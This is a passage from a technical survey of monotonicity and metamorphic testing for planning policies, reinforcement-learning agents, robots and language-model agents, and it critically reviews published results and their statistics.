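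For each task, random walks produced up to 200 test states within eight hours. Each oracle then had four hours, including the time needed to compute the dominance function. Its rivals all look for a cheaper plan and could spend up to 30 minutes on a state:

- A\* search finds the cheapest plan if it finishes in time.
- Enforced hill climbing finds some plan quickly, though often not the cheapest.
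- A greedy search stops after 1,000 steps. Bound maintenance uses the same search.
- Aras is a tool that improves an existing plan. If the policy has found no plan, hill climbing takes over.
- A look-ahead method tries every sequence of up to two actions and then lets the policy continue.

The comparison uses only the 10,606 states that every oracle in the comparison processed. Six domains have results for all the oracles. The table shows the percentage of states that each oracle flagged as bugs, and its "best rival" is whichever search method did best in that domain:

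| Domain | State morphing | Bound maintenance, no search | Bound maintenance, 1,000 steps | Best rival | Bound maintenance with Aras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floortile | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Gripper | 11.0 | 32.9 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| MBlocks | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Satellite | 42.7 | 52.7 | 53.1 | 54.5 | 58.1 |
| Storage | 10.8 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| Transport | 25.0 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 35.4 |

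If the software is correct, none of these reports is a false alarm, because each rests on a proof or a concrete better plan. The percentages are therefore lower bounds on the share of states that are bugs.

State morphing did well in Satellite, where the task is to point satellites and take pictures, but poorly in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues blame the poor result on the limit of ten changed states, which they set because ASNets are slow to run.

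The paper calls bound maintenance without search "already very effective". That is fair for Satellite and Transport, but the method found nothing in MBlocks and far less than state morphing in Storage.

With 1,000 steps of search, bound maintenance found more bugs in every domain than the same search alone. In Gripper it flagged 84.0% of states, compared with 64.0% for the search alone, so comparing states clearly helps. Adding Aras and hill climbing gave the most reliable oracle, although among the domains in the table, its lead over the best rival is noticeable only in Satellite. It did less well in Blocks, one of the three domains with incomplete results, where it flagged 34.7% of states while the oracles together flagged 69.2%.

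Speed is a stronger argument for bound maintenance. In Blocks, Scanalyzer and Transport, the best search method eventually found more bugs, but it took more than half an hour to catch up. Someone who wants a few dozen bugs quickly may therefore prefer bound maintenance.

### Later tests on planning policies

*New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) keeps the best of these oracles and changes how the test states are chosen. Its random walks are biased towards states from which the policy's run looks wasteful. One measure is high when the run has travelled far but could return to where it was at a low action cost, which suggests that it is going in circles. Another compares the action cost of each stretch of the run with an estimate for the direct route. A third checks whether the estimated distance to the goal falls as fast as the action cost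 rises.

These measures rely on rough estimates, so they only suggest where to look, and the oracle still has to prove each bug. In an elevator domain, preferring runs with detours raised the share of flagged states from 75.0% to 92.6%. In Floortile, it lowered the share from 11.3% to 5.2%. In Gripper, where the 2023 experiment had flagged 84% of states, the oracle found no bugs in the new experiment, however the states were chosen. The new experiment used a different implementation of ASNets, so the policy had probably improved. Such percentages depend at least as much on the quality of the policy as on the quality of the oracle.

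*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) tested bound maintenance again on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, with up to 100 test states and a two-hour limit per task. It separates states where the policy reached the goal and states where it failed. In Satellite, comparing states without search flagged 18.1% of the states where the policy reached the goal, and the version with search and Aras flagged 47.0%. In Blocksworld, the figures were 0.3% and 33.4%.

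Comparing states on its own beat Aras in only one domain for this group, Miconic, with 46.8% against 15.2%. It looks better for some of the states where the policy failed. In Transport, it flagged 91.5% of those, against 64.9% for hill climbing. The comparison's usefulness without search evidently depends heavily on the domain.

Sievers and colleagues also found a source of upper limits that requires no notion of difficulty. Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, which are normally discarded. If one of them reaches the goal more efficiently from the same state, that state is a bug in the final policy. They kept 20 such versions and tried up to five on each state. In Blocksworld, this flagged 65.3% of the states the final policy had solved, about twice as many as bound maintenance with search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it flagged only 4.8%, while bound maintenance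 with search flagged 28.5%. Their best oracle combines both methods and lets each use the limits found by the other.

All of these comparisons work in only one direction. For instance, a result from an earlier version of the policy proves a bug only when it has a lower cost. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of relation to test planning programs that are supposed to return the lowest-cost plan. For example, if an action that costs 2 leads from *s* to *s*′, the lowest-cost plan from *s* can cost at most 2 more than the lowest-cost plan from *s*′. A planner that returns a plan of cost 12 for *s* and one of cost 9 for *s*′ has therefore made a mistake at *s*.

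### Planning with chance

Highway and LunarLander include chance events, so a dominance function for them would have to compare failure rates or average costs. For every move from the harder state, the easier state would need a move that does at least as well, taking into account all possible outcomes and their probabilities. This might still be simple in the parcel task. If loading sometimes fails and the robot has to try again, already having the parcel on board saves at least one attempt. But Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues leave probabilistic planning to future work, because dominance functions would first have to be extended to handle it.

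*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks in which an action can have several possible outcomes, with no probabilities assigned to them. A policy is safe from a state if no possible outcome ever leads to an unsafe situation. The state is a bug if the tested policy is unsafe from it but some other policy is safe.

Jain and colleagues' oracles search directly for a safe policy instead of comparing pairs of states. To save time, the search can be restricted to policies that depart from the tested one at most once in any run. If such a policy is safe, changing a single decision would have been enough to avoid the failure. Jain and colleagues report that these searches often finish very quickly. When they do, a tester has less need for a monotonicity test, because the search itself determines whether the failure was avoidable.

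### General relations for game agents

*MDPMORPH* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes nine relations for agents in games like those in the π-fuzz experiments. The relations are meant to apply to almost any task, and none of them involves an easier start. Three require the agent to choose the same or nearly the same first action after a slight change to the starting state, and three require the run to end similarly after such a change. Two more require repeated runs from an identical start to pass through similar states and earn similar rewards.

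Only the remaining relation is one-directional. It requires a longer run to earn at least a set amount more reward than a shorter run from the same start. This makes sense in Cart Pole, where each step with the pole upright earns a point. But in LunarLander, firing the engines reduces the score, so even a good policy's total can fall for a while.

The relations about slight changes can also fail for a good policy, because a tiny change in angle may change the correct action. A pole that leans very slightly to the left needs a push to the left, and one that leans very slightly to the right needs a push to the right.

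Li and colleagues deal with such cases by adjusting how much difference each relation allows. Their program runs 4,000 tests on the original agent and loosens a relation whenever the agent violates it. The original agent then passes, whether or not it has faults. As they explain in a companion paper, *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, thresholds set this way work only for checking later versions of the same agent. A tester who wants to find faults in the original has to choose the thresholds by hand.

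To evaluate the relations, they damaged the networks of trained agents in three games, for example by scrambling weights or switching off a layer. On average, a relation detected 84% of the damaged agents. But most of the damaged agents performed so badly that counting completed tasks would have exposed them. In Cart Pole and BipedalWalker, the original agents completed 95% and 90% of their tasks, while at least half of the damaged ones completed none.

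## Has the test been applied to robots and language-model agents?

Most of MDPMORPH's relations require an agent to behave the same way after a slight change, and recent tests of robots and tool-using language models are mostly similar. These tests count any difference after a supposedly harmless change as a fault, even an improvement. A monotonicity test finds a fault only when the agent does worse on the easier version.

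The clearest monotonicity test of an agent in work from 2025 and 2026 is still the small Cart Pole experiment with Gimitest. The larger studies of robots and tool-using agents didn't include one, although their set-ups could support it. Studies of language models come closer when they pair a question with a harder one that contains it, or give the model extra help on the same question.

### Robots that follow instructions

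A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick the apple" and turns them into movements of a robot arm. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on two simulated robots. The four tasks were picking up an object, moving it near another, putting it on another and putting it inside another. Each task has a goal check. For example, to pass the pick-up check, the robot must lift the object at least 2 cm for five consecutive frames.

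They took 1,864 runs that had passed the goal check and changed each one in five ways. This gave 9,320 pairs and more than 11,000 runs in total. Each relation predicts how the change should affect the path of the robot's hand:

- If a synonym replaces the verb ("grab" for "pick"), the path should stay the same.
- If an extra object appears 10 cm from the target, the path should stay the same.
- If the brightness of the light changes slightly, the path should stay the same.
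- If the instruction becomes "don't pick the apple", the path should change.
- If the target moves, the path should change roughly in proportion.

To compare two paths, Valle and colleagues use the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither ever turns back, this is the length of the shortest leash that would let both finish. They tried three tolerances:

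| Tolerance | Pairs that violated a relation | Share of all pairs | Violations in which the changed run also failed the goal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 7,182 | 77% | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 4,510 | 48% | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 2,300 | 25% | 1,418 |

(The paper prints one of the counts behind the last row as 8882, but its totals add up only with 882.)

These rates mostly reflect the choice of tolerances. Valle and colleagues set them at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. In tests where the path should stay the same, roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of pairs will therefore exceed them, however good the robots are. Valle and colleagues also note that runs can differ by chance, but they don't report how much two runs of an unchanged task differ.

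With the 30 cm tolerance, adding an object caused the highest violation rate of any relation in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But a different path isn't always a fault, because a robot might reasonably give the new object more room.

None of the five relations has a direction, but it would be easy to add one to the relation about extra objects. Removing the object is a plausible relaxation, because the arm can repeat the movements that worked when the object was there. The tester would have to exclude scenes where the object keeps the target from rolling away. If the robot can pick up an apple with a can beside it but fails once the can is gone, the failure was avoidable.

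Valle and colleagues started only from successful runs, so their pairs can't include a case where the robot fails in the emptier scene but succeeds once an object is added. To look for these monotonicity violations, a tester could take the failed runs they set aside, add an object to each scene and check whether the robot now succeeds.

### What Gimitest adds

Gimitest, the tool that Gross and colleagues used for Cart Pole, works with either kind of relation, but the tester has to supply the relation. Standard reinforcement-learning environments have one function that starts a new run and another that carries out an action. Gimitest lets the tester insert code before and after each function, so a test can change the starting state or a state in the middle of a run.

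In one of their examples, they double the gravity for a lunar lander and expect the agent to use more thrust. This predicts the agent's actions, not whether it lands. A monotonicity test could instead reduce the gravity and check that the agent still lands, but someone would first have to show that lower gravity makes landing no harder. That may not hold, because the thrusts that worked under the original gravity would now slow the craft too early.

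The Cart Pole experiment compares outcomes in one direction, but it uses the doubtful relaxation discussed earlier. Gross and colleagues don't say how many pairs they tried, so the violation rate is unknown.

The Gimitest paper demonstrates the tool on games and simple control problems, but doesn't study its use with external simulators such as CARLA, which researchers use for self-driving cars. Gimitest could make the monotonicity test easier to run on robots, but these demonstrations don't show that the test works on them.

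### Tool-using agents in ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tests language-model agents that complete tasks by calling tools, such as a calendar or a flight search. The tools change a simulated database, and a program checks whether the database's final state meets the goal. The 1,280 runs test two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

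In one part of the benchmark, Gupta rewords the request, for instance with synonyms, irrelevant details or a correction partway through. The agent may call different tools, but the final database should still meet the same goal. With Gemini, the success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% (141 of 160) at the stronger level of rewording.

This relation has no direction, because both versions of the request should lead to success. A request without the irrelevant details is arguably easier, but the benchmark mixes that change with others.

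Another part makes some tool calls time out, hit a usage limit or return incomplete data. This change has a natural direction, because an agent that can book a flight despite a time-out should also be able to book it without one. Gupta reports that with these faults, the success rate fell by 7.5 percentage points for one agent design and by 10 for another.

These average rates don't show whether an agent ever completed a task with a fault and failed the same task without it. Gupta ran each agent only twice per task and setting, too few times to distinguish such a case from chance. Some of the averages also differ by only a few successes. Gupta concludes that usage limits harm performance most, but the pass rates correspond to 75 successes in 80 runs with usage limits alone and 77 with a mixture of faults.

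### Questions that contain easier ones

ConsisEval, an earlier test of language models, pairs each easy question with a harder one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which has 732 pairs in mathematics, programming and following instructions. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The harder question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are.

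The easy questions came from existing benchmarks. GPT-4 wrote several harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best one and corrected it where necessary. They checked that the harder question required all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, and more.

For pair *i*, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the model answers the easy question correctly and *qᵢ* the probability for the harder one. The consistency score is

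(*p*₁*q*₁ + … + *pₙqₙ*) / (*q*₁ + … + *qₙ*)

This is the probability of a correct answer to the easy question, given a correct answer to the harder one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 92.2%, while the lowest was 51.0%, for a much smaller model. Multiplying the success rate on the harder questions by 100% minus the score gives the figures in the last column for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Subject | Easy question right | Harder question right | Consistency score | Harder right but easy wrong |
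|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 85.5% | 80.8% | 88.1% | 9.6% |
| Following instructions | 84.2% | 74.4% | 91.8% | 6.1% |
| Mathematics | 96.2% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 3.0% |

The last column includes ordinary chance errors, so it isn't the rate of monotonicity violations. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each easy question correctly and a 60% chance for each harder one. Its consistency score is only 90%, even though it is more likely to get the easy question right in every pair.

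A monotonicity test would compare *pᵢ* with *qᵢ* within each pair. Yang and colleagues considered reporting the share of pairs in which the easy question had the higher success rate, but dropped the idea because pairs with close success rates needed too many samples. For the largest models, they usually stopped sampling after three answers if at least one was correct, so the estimated success rate could then only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

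They did examine individual mathematics pairs in which GPT-4 seemed to do better on the harder question. In one, it reached the right answer to the easy question, then used an irrelevant detail in an extra step that made its final answer wrong. In others, it misread the question or made an arithmetic error.

### Why containment is better than a difficulty rating

The hard question contains the easy one, which is a reason to expect success on the easy one, much as being able to copy the actions is in a game. A solver can count the windows by counting the six bedrooms and doubling the result, so it can answer the easy question by stopping after the first step.

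Even pairs that people have checked may not fit this pattern exactly. In another ConsisEval pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The easy question is how many fruits he has, which is 200 + 290 = 490. The harder question adds oranges, apples and prices, and its answer is the total value of the fruit. Its solution uses the 290 pears but not the total of 490. A model that can price the fruit can surely add 200 and 290, so it is still reasonable to expect it to answer the easy question, but that expectation now depends on a judgement about skills.

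A difficulty rating gives a weaker reason to expect a model that solves the harder question to solve the easier one, because the two questions may have nothing in common. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) describes language models as solving challenging problems while often failing "seemingly simpler ones". A problem that seems simple to a person may require a skill the model lacks, while the harder problem may closely resemble one it saw in training.

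Ratings based on other models have the same weakness. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) estimates the difficulty of mathematics problems from the results of a group of models. One model, Qwen3-8B, correctly solved an equation with complex numbers that had a difficulty of 0.750. But it failed a problem with a difficulty of only 0.125, which gives √(*x* + 2) = 2 and asks for (*x* + 2)². (The answer is 16.)

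This may not be a true violation, because solving the complex equation doesn't involve solving the other one. The model's answer to the complex equation changed under several rewordings, so its original success may have been partly luck. The paper also notes that the choice of models in the group affects the difficulty estimates.

Benchmark questions also differ from the game experiments because they have known answers, so the tester can mark a wrong answer as an avoidable error without comparing it with a harder question. The harder question helps explain the error. If the model reliably answers a harder question that contains the easy one, it probably failed the easy one for some reason other than a missing skill.

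### Extra help on the same problem

A tester can keep the question and add help instead of writing a harder one. Correct help that the model is free to ignore can't make the problem harder, because the model can always proceed as if the help weren't there. This argument is often stronger than one based on the steps that two different questions share.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on mathematics problems with three levels of help. At the first level, the model saw only the problem. At the second, it also received a roadmap of intermediate steps, and at the third, the correct answers to those steps as well. A problem counted as solved at a given level if at least one of the model's eight attempts was correct. The main set has 354 problems, chosen because a small base model had failed them but could solve their steps separately.

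Models usually solved more problems with help. One of the six solved 96 problems without help, 123 with the roadmap, and 140 with the roadmap and answers. However, it solved 165 at one or more of the three levels, so it failed 25 problems in all eight attempts with the most help despite solving them with less.

These 25 problems, about 15% of the 165, are candidates for monotonicity violations, but many could be due to chance. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts will still fail eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Confirming a violation would require comparing success rates over many more attempts.

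On a smaller set of 38 competition problems, another model solved 17 with the roadmap and 15 with both the roadmap and the answers. So at least two problems went from solved to unsolved when the model got more help, though this could be chance.

Wang and colleagues don't count these reversals, because they classify each problem by the lowest level of help at which the model solved it. Their main finding is what they call the composition gap. Depending on the model, there were 33% to 48% of problems where the model solved every tested step separately but never the whole problem, even with help. The range falls to 24% to 37% after they remove apparent grading errors. The gap is not a monotonicity violation, because the whole problem is harder than its steps.

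The opposite result, where a model solves the whole problem but fails one of its steps, would be more suspicious. Even then, the model may have found another solution that avoids the step, since the roadmap shows only one.

Other studies also make tasks easier by supplying part of the work, but report averages. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), two models that answer questions about images scored 0.53 without help, 0.58 with a relevant sub-question, and 0.71 with the sub-question and its correct answer. *STaD* (2026) found that, on one kind of scheduling task, the success rate was 44% with help on two intermediate skills, nearly double the rate with help on one. Neither result shows how often a model solved a task without help but failed it with help.

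### Why a falling average is not enough

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes time-horizon curves that relate a system's success rate to how long the tasks take skilled people. The average success rate falls as tasks get longer, but there can still be many cases where a system completes a long task and fails a shorter one.

Suppose a benchmark has ten short tasks and ten long ones, and each long task contains a different short one. A deterministic agent completes eight short tasks and five long ones. If the two short tasks it fails are part of long tasks it completes, two of the ten pairs violate monotonicity. If they are part of long tasks it also fails, none do, but the success rates are still 80% on short tasks and 50% on long ones.

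More generally, let *p* be the success rate on the easier tasks and *q* the success rate on the harder ones. The share of pairs that are violations is

- at least *q* − *p*, or 0 if that is negative,
- at most *q* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller.

In the example, the share is between 0% and 20%. The averages alone are enough to prove a violation only if the success rate is higher on the harder tasks.

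The tasks behind a time-horizon curve usually can't be paired for a monotonicity test. A four-hour task doesn't normally contain the benchmark's ten-minute tasks, and the time a person needs measures difficulty for humans. An agent might build a standard website that would take a person hours, then fail a short task in an obscure programming language. That failure would show that the agent's abilities are uneven, but it wouldn't be a monotonicity violation.

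### A test for a booking agent

One could build a monotonicity test for a tool-using agent from Gupta's travel tasks. In one task, the agent has to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris, and the database contains only two flights. The tester already knows that the task can be completed and which flight is correct, so a simple goal check is enough.

Suppose instead that the agent has to book a trip with several connections and hotels within a fixed budget, from a database so large that nobody knows whether a suitable trip exists. If the agent fails with a budget of $1,000, the tester can't tell whether it made a mistake. The test could then work like this:

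1. Reset the database and give the agent the same request with a budget of $900. Change nothing else.
2. If the agent now books a valid trip, save its tool calls.
3. Reset the database again, set the budget back to $1,000 and replay those calls without the agent. If the final state passes the goal check, the first failure was avoidable.
4. To find out whether the agent really does worse with the larger budget, run it many times with each budget. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and hosted models may not let the tester fix a seed.

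At the earlier estimate of 155 runs per state, testing two states would take 310 runs. Gupta's runs with GPT-4o cost about $2 per hundred in December 2024, so 310 runs of similar length would have cost about $6. A complicated trip would need more tool calls and cost more.

The relaxation holds because any trip that costs at most $900 also fits a budget of $1,000. It would fail if the user asked the agent to spend as much of the budget as possible, or if the booking site raised its prices for customers with more to spend.

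The same test could use tool faults instead of budgets. For example, the first hotel search might time out in the harder version and succeed in the easier one. The tester should attach the time-out to that search rather than to "the third tool call", for the same reason that each chance event in a simulator needs its own random number.

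## What does a failed or a passed test prove?

Suppose the booking agent finds a valid trip in 90% of its runs with a budget of $900 but in only 80% with $1,000, over enough runs to rule out sampling error. The agent could have done better with $1,000, because any method that works 90% of the time with the smaller budget works at least as often with the larger one. This holds whatever the agent's design or training.

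The tester still doesn't know which decision was wrong, how well the best possible agent would do, or how often users ask for such trips.

### Finding the wrong decision

A state is a bug if something avoidable later goes wrong, so the policy's first action there may be good. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. If the car turned a corner 27 steps earlier, the state at the corner is a bug too, because the crash was still avoidable from there.

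A policy can fail even if each action it chooses belongs to some optimal policy. Blaming a state only when the action chosen there belongs to no optimal policy would therefore miss some failures. *Debugging a Policy* contains a small counterexample, which works like two rooms that each have an exit and a door to the other room. The goal is to get outside, however long it takes. A policy that always walks into the other room never gets out. But walking from the first room to the second is optimal if the policy then takes the exit, and the same is true in reverse.

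Jain and colleagues look for the step that takes the system from a state where some policy is safe to one where no policy is. In a task without chance, a failed run from a solvable state contains exactly one such step, because nothing after it can prevent the failure. If actions can have several outcomes, a run may contain more than one, since a lucky outcome can return the system to a state where some policy is safe. Their program works backwards from the end of the run and reuses earlier results. The hard part is proving that no policy is safe after the step, because this means ruling out every policy.

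A monotonicity violation can provide a clue with less work if nothing happens by chance and the actions copied from the harder state also succeed from the easier one. The tester replays the first *k* copied actions from the easier state and then lets the policy take over. The run fails when *k* = 0 and succeeds when all the actions are replayed, so there must be some *k* where the policy fails if it takes over after *k* actions but succeeds if it takes over one action later. Replacing the policy's next action after those *k* actions with the copied one prevents the failure.

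The tester can find such a point among 200 actions in about eight runs by repeatedly halving the range. But this decision is on the copied path, and the policy may have gone wrong elsewhere in its own failed run.

### How serious is the fault?

*Debugging a Policy* measures a bug's severity by the testing-objective gap, which is the difference between the policy's result and the best possible one. At a state *t*, this gap is P(π, *t*) − P\*(*t*) for failures and C(π, *t*) − *h*\*(*t*) for plan costs.

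A violation gives a lower limit on this gap. If *t* is easier than *s*, the gap at *t* minus the gap at *s* equals

[P(π, *t*) − P(π, *s*)] + [P\*(*s*) − P\*(*t*)]

The second bracket can't be negative, because the best result from the easier state is at least as good as the best result from the harder one. The gap at *t* is therefore larger than the gap at *s* by at least the measured difference in failure rates.

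In the earlier example, the crash rates were 15% from the easier state and 10% from the harder one, so this guarantees a gap of at least five percentage points at the easier state. If the best driver would crash in only 4% of runs from the harder state, the gap is six points there and at least 11 at the easier state.

The lower limit can be far below the true gap. In the parcel task, the comparison proved that the policy's cost of 9 was at least 2 too high, but an optimal plan has a cost of 1, so the true gap is 8. A small measured difference therefore doesn't show that the fault is minor. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* suggests that bound maintenance could be used to look for large gaps instead of finding many bugs quickly, but leaves this to future work.

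In a game without chance, the gap in failure probability is always 0 or 1, so it can't rank avoidable crashes. Jain and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions in a run would have to change to make the policy safe. A bug that needs one change may be easier to fix than one that needs five. Some bugs have no finite count, because a safe policy would have to keep departing from the tested one in a loop. The count reflects the work of repair more than the harm, since one wrong steering decision can cause the worst crash.

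The harm also depends on how often the state occurs. A situation that arises in one drive out of 100,000 and has a gap of 50 percentage points would cause about five avoidable crashes per million drives. One that arises in one drive out of 100 and has a gap of one point would cause about 100. A pool of states from random walks can't provide these frequencies, so the tester would need records of the policy in normal use.

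### When the reward is to blame

A policy can violate monotonicity even if training worked perfectly. Suppose a crash costs 100 points, and a safe arrival earns 30 points for fast driving and 20 for slow driving. The policy can choose its speed on each road:

| | Crashes, easy road | Average reward, easy road | Crashes, hard road | Average reward, hard road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5% | 23.5 | 40% | −22.0 |
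| Slow | 1% | 18.8 | 1% | 18.8 |

For example, driving fast on the easy road earns an average of 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 100 = 23.5 points. The policy with the highest reward drives fast on the easy road and slowly on the hard one. It therefore crashes in 5% of runs on the easy road but only 1% on the hard road.

The test correctly reports this, because slow driving would reduce the crash rate on the easy road to 1%. But the policy already earns the highest possible reward, so more training with the same reward can't help. The designer would have to raise the penalty for a crash above 217.5 points, the penalty at which both speeds earn the same average reward on the easy road.

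Something similar may explain part of the Highway results. Enişer notes that the discount in that game, which shrinks rewards by 5% per step, encourages fast driving. It also shrinks the penalty for a later crash. Discounted to the start of the road, arriving after 24 steps earns 29.2 points, arriving after 30 steps earns 21.5, and crashing at step 20 loses 35.8. A policy that maximises this reward would therefore take a risk of almost 12% of crashing at step 20 to arrive six steps sooner. The Highway experiments don't separate violations of this kind from mistakes in learning.

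*Debugging a Policy* defends testing a policy for something other than what it learned to maximise, though one could call this unfair. It argues that avoiding failure is a "must-have" for a driver, whereas a learned policy can't necessarily be expected to achieve the best possible travel time.

To check whether the reward might be responsible, the tester can repeat the comparison with average reward instead of the failure rate. In the example, the policy earns more on the easy road than on the hard one, so it passes this version of the test. If a policy crashes more often from the easier state but also earns more there, the reward is a likely cause, although the policy might also have learned badly.

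*Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs* (Eniser, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward-based test, which flags the easier state if the policy earns less from it than from the harder state in all of a set number of paired runs. Such a test needs a stronger relaxation, because the easier state must allow at least as much reward as the harder one, in addition to at least as much safety. In LunarLander, lowering the ground could break this condition, since a longer descent may need more engine power and firing the engines reduces the reward.

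### States unlike those in training

An easier state may be very different from the states the policy was trained on. For example, if a policy learned to drive in dense traffic, its training may not have included any empty roads. A critic could say that a crash on an empty road shows only a lack of relevant training.

That may well be the cause, but the crash was still avoidable. The argument about copying the actions doesn't depend on what the policy has seen before.

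The objection matters more when deciding whether to fix the fault. Empty roads are common at night, so a car that crashes on them isn't ready for use, and adding such roads to its training may be enough to fix it. But if a delivery robot will only ever work in a hall with a pillar in the middle, its behaviour without the pillar has no direct consequences. A failure there may still be a useful clue, because the robot may be using the pillar as a landmark and could get lost if someone hid it behind boxes.

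The objection also depends on whether the tester relaxed or tightened the original state. If the tester relaxes a state and the policy then fails, the failure occurs in the edited state, which may be unfamiliar. If the policy fails in a state but succeeds after the tester tightens it, the failure occurs in the original state. When the original states come from records of normal use, nobody can dismiss such a failure as the result of an artificial scene. In π-fuzz, however, the original states come mostly from random actions, so some of them may be unfamiliar too.

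### Policies that pass without being good

A passed test proves much less than a failed one. Consider four policies with these failure rates:

| Policy | Failures from the easier state | Failures from the harder state | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% | passes |
| B | 100% | 100% | passes |
| C | 40% | 40% | passes |
| D | 3% | 1% | violation |

D is far safer than B and C, but it is the only one that fails the test. B can never fail it, because a violation requires some success from the harder state. C passes because it is equally poor in both states. The number of violations can rise as a policy improves, since a policy that fails everywhere at the start of training has none.

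The planning version has the same limitation, because its criterion applies only if the policy reaches the goal from the comparison state. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues included only tasks that the policy could solve from the normal start, explaining that "testing very bad policies is not meaningful".

A pass is also uninformative if both states are unsolvable. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* points out that an unsolvable test case gives no information about the quality of a policy.

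Anyone who publishes a test result should therefore give the policy's success rates from both the easier and the harder states. With single runs, it also helps to count how many pairs gave the test a chance to find something. Suppose two policies each face 1,000 pairs:

- The first succeeds from the harder state in 50 pairs and then fails from the easier state in 10 of those. It has violations in 1% of all pairs, but in 20% of the pairs where one was possible.
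- The second succeeds from the harder state in 900 pairs and fails from the easier state in 18 of those. It has violations in 1.8% of all pairs, but in only 2% of the pairs where one was possible.

The report should also describe where the states came from and how varied they were, because results from a thousand nearly identical traffic scenes are weak evidence of how the policy behaves in different scenes. It should give the size of the changes too, since large ones can hide faults.

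Finally, readers need to know how many comparisons were made and how many runs each one used. If 300 randomly chosen pairs show no violation, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% would leave only about a 5% chance of finding none. This result applies only to the kinds of states and changes that were sampled, so a test of 300 changes to one state gives evidence only about that state.

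Even with all these figures, a pass can't rule out missed faults. The test performed almost as well as a perfect search in Highway, but comparing states without search found almost no faults in some planning domains.

### Do repairs hold on new states?

A reported fault is most useful if it helps someone improve the policy. Enişer tried retraining, with mixed results. Eniser, Lin and colleagues tried a similar method on six games, with 500 or 1,000 pairs of states for each game and 50 rounds of testing during training. States that failed in several rounds were more likely to be chosen for practice.

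They trained five times with each method and compared policies with similar rewards. The new method clearly reduced the number of bugs in Highway and LunarLander. The improvement was small in two grid games, Dynamic Obstacle and Go To Object. In Intersection, a driving game, it reduced bugs at some reward levels but increased them at another. In BipedalWalker, it helped at some reward levels and made little difference at the others. It also produced high-reward policies slightly less often than normal training.

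These results don't show that the repairs hold on new states. Eniser and colleagues counted bugs in the same pool of pairs that supplied the practice states, and they don't describe a separate set for the final comparison. A policy that had only learned what to do in those states would show the same improvement. The researchers acknowledge a risk of this kind in Go To Object, where training could fit the few bugs too closely. They used the bug states less often in that game because using them more could lower the reward from ordinary starts.

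Fewer violations could also mean that a policy now does worse from the harder states. Comparing policies with similar rewards makes this less likely, but those rewards come from ordinary starts, not from the states in the pool. A better check would set aside some pairs before training, exclude close neighbours of the practice states, and report success rates from both states in each remaining pair.

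Another approach changes the policy's actions without retraining it. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract simple rules from a policy's behaviour. In Pac-Man, one rule is to go north if the nearest pellet is to the north, a particular ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks either direction. They then extend these rules to related situations, for instance by swapping directions, and make the policy follow the new rules during play. If this improves the score, the policy had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in the related one.

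Tappler and colleagues tested the method in six Pac-Man environments and five driving environments, and report that using the rules revealed weaknesses and improved reward. Since the rules apply during play, they can correct the policy in states that nobody tested. But they come from relations between single actions rather than from comparing easier and harder starts. A higher average reward also doesn't show how many avoidable failures remain.

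Test results can also help choose between versions of a policy. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025) use them in *On Picking Good Policies* to select promising versions during training and the final version afterwards. In their experiments with ASNets, this produced good policies more reliably. The chosen version still needs testing on new states, because picking the best of many versions favours one that happened to do well on the tested states.

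The 2026 method of Sievers and colleagues, which compares a policy with earlier versions of itself, could also help with repairs. Each bug it finds comes with an earlier version that does better from the same state. A developer could switch to that version in that state or train the final policy to imitate it. A monotonicity violation can also provide an example to imitate if the actions copied from the harder state succeed from the easier one.

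Extra practice wouldn't fix the driver in the reward example, because driving fast on the easy road would still earn the most points. Choosing a version that crashes less often might help, but that version would earn fewer points.
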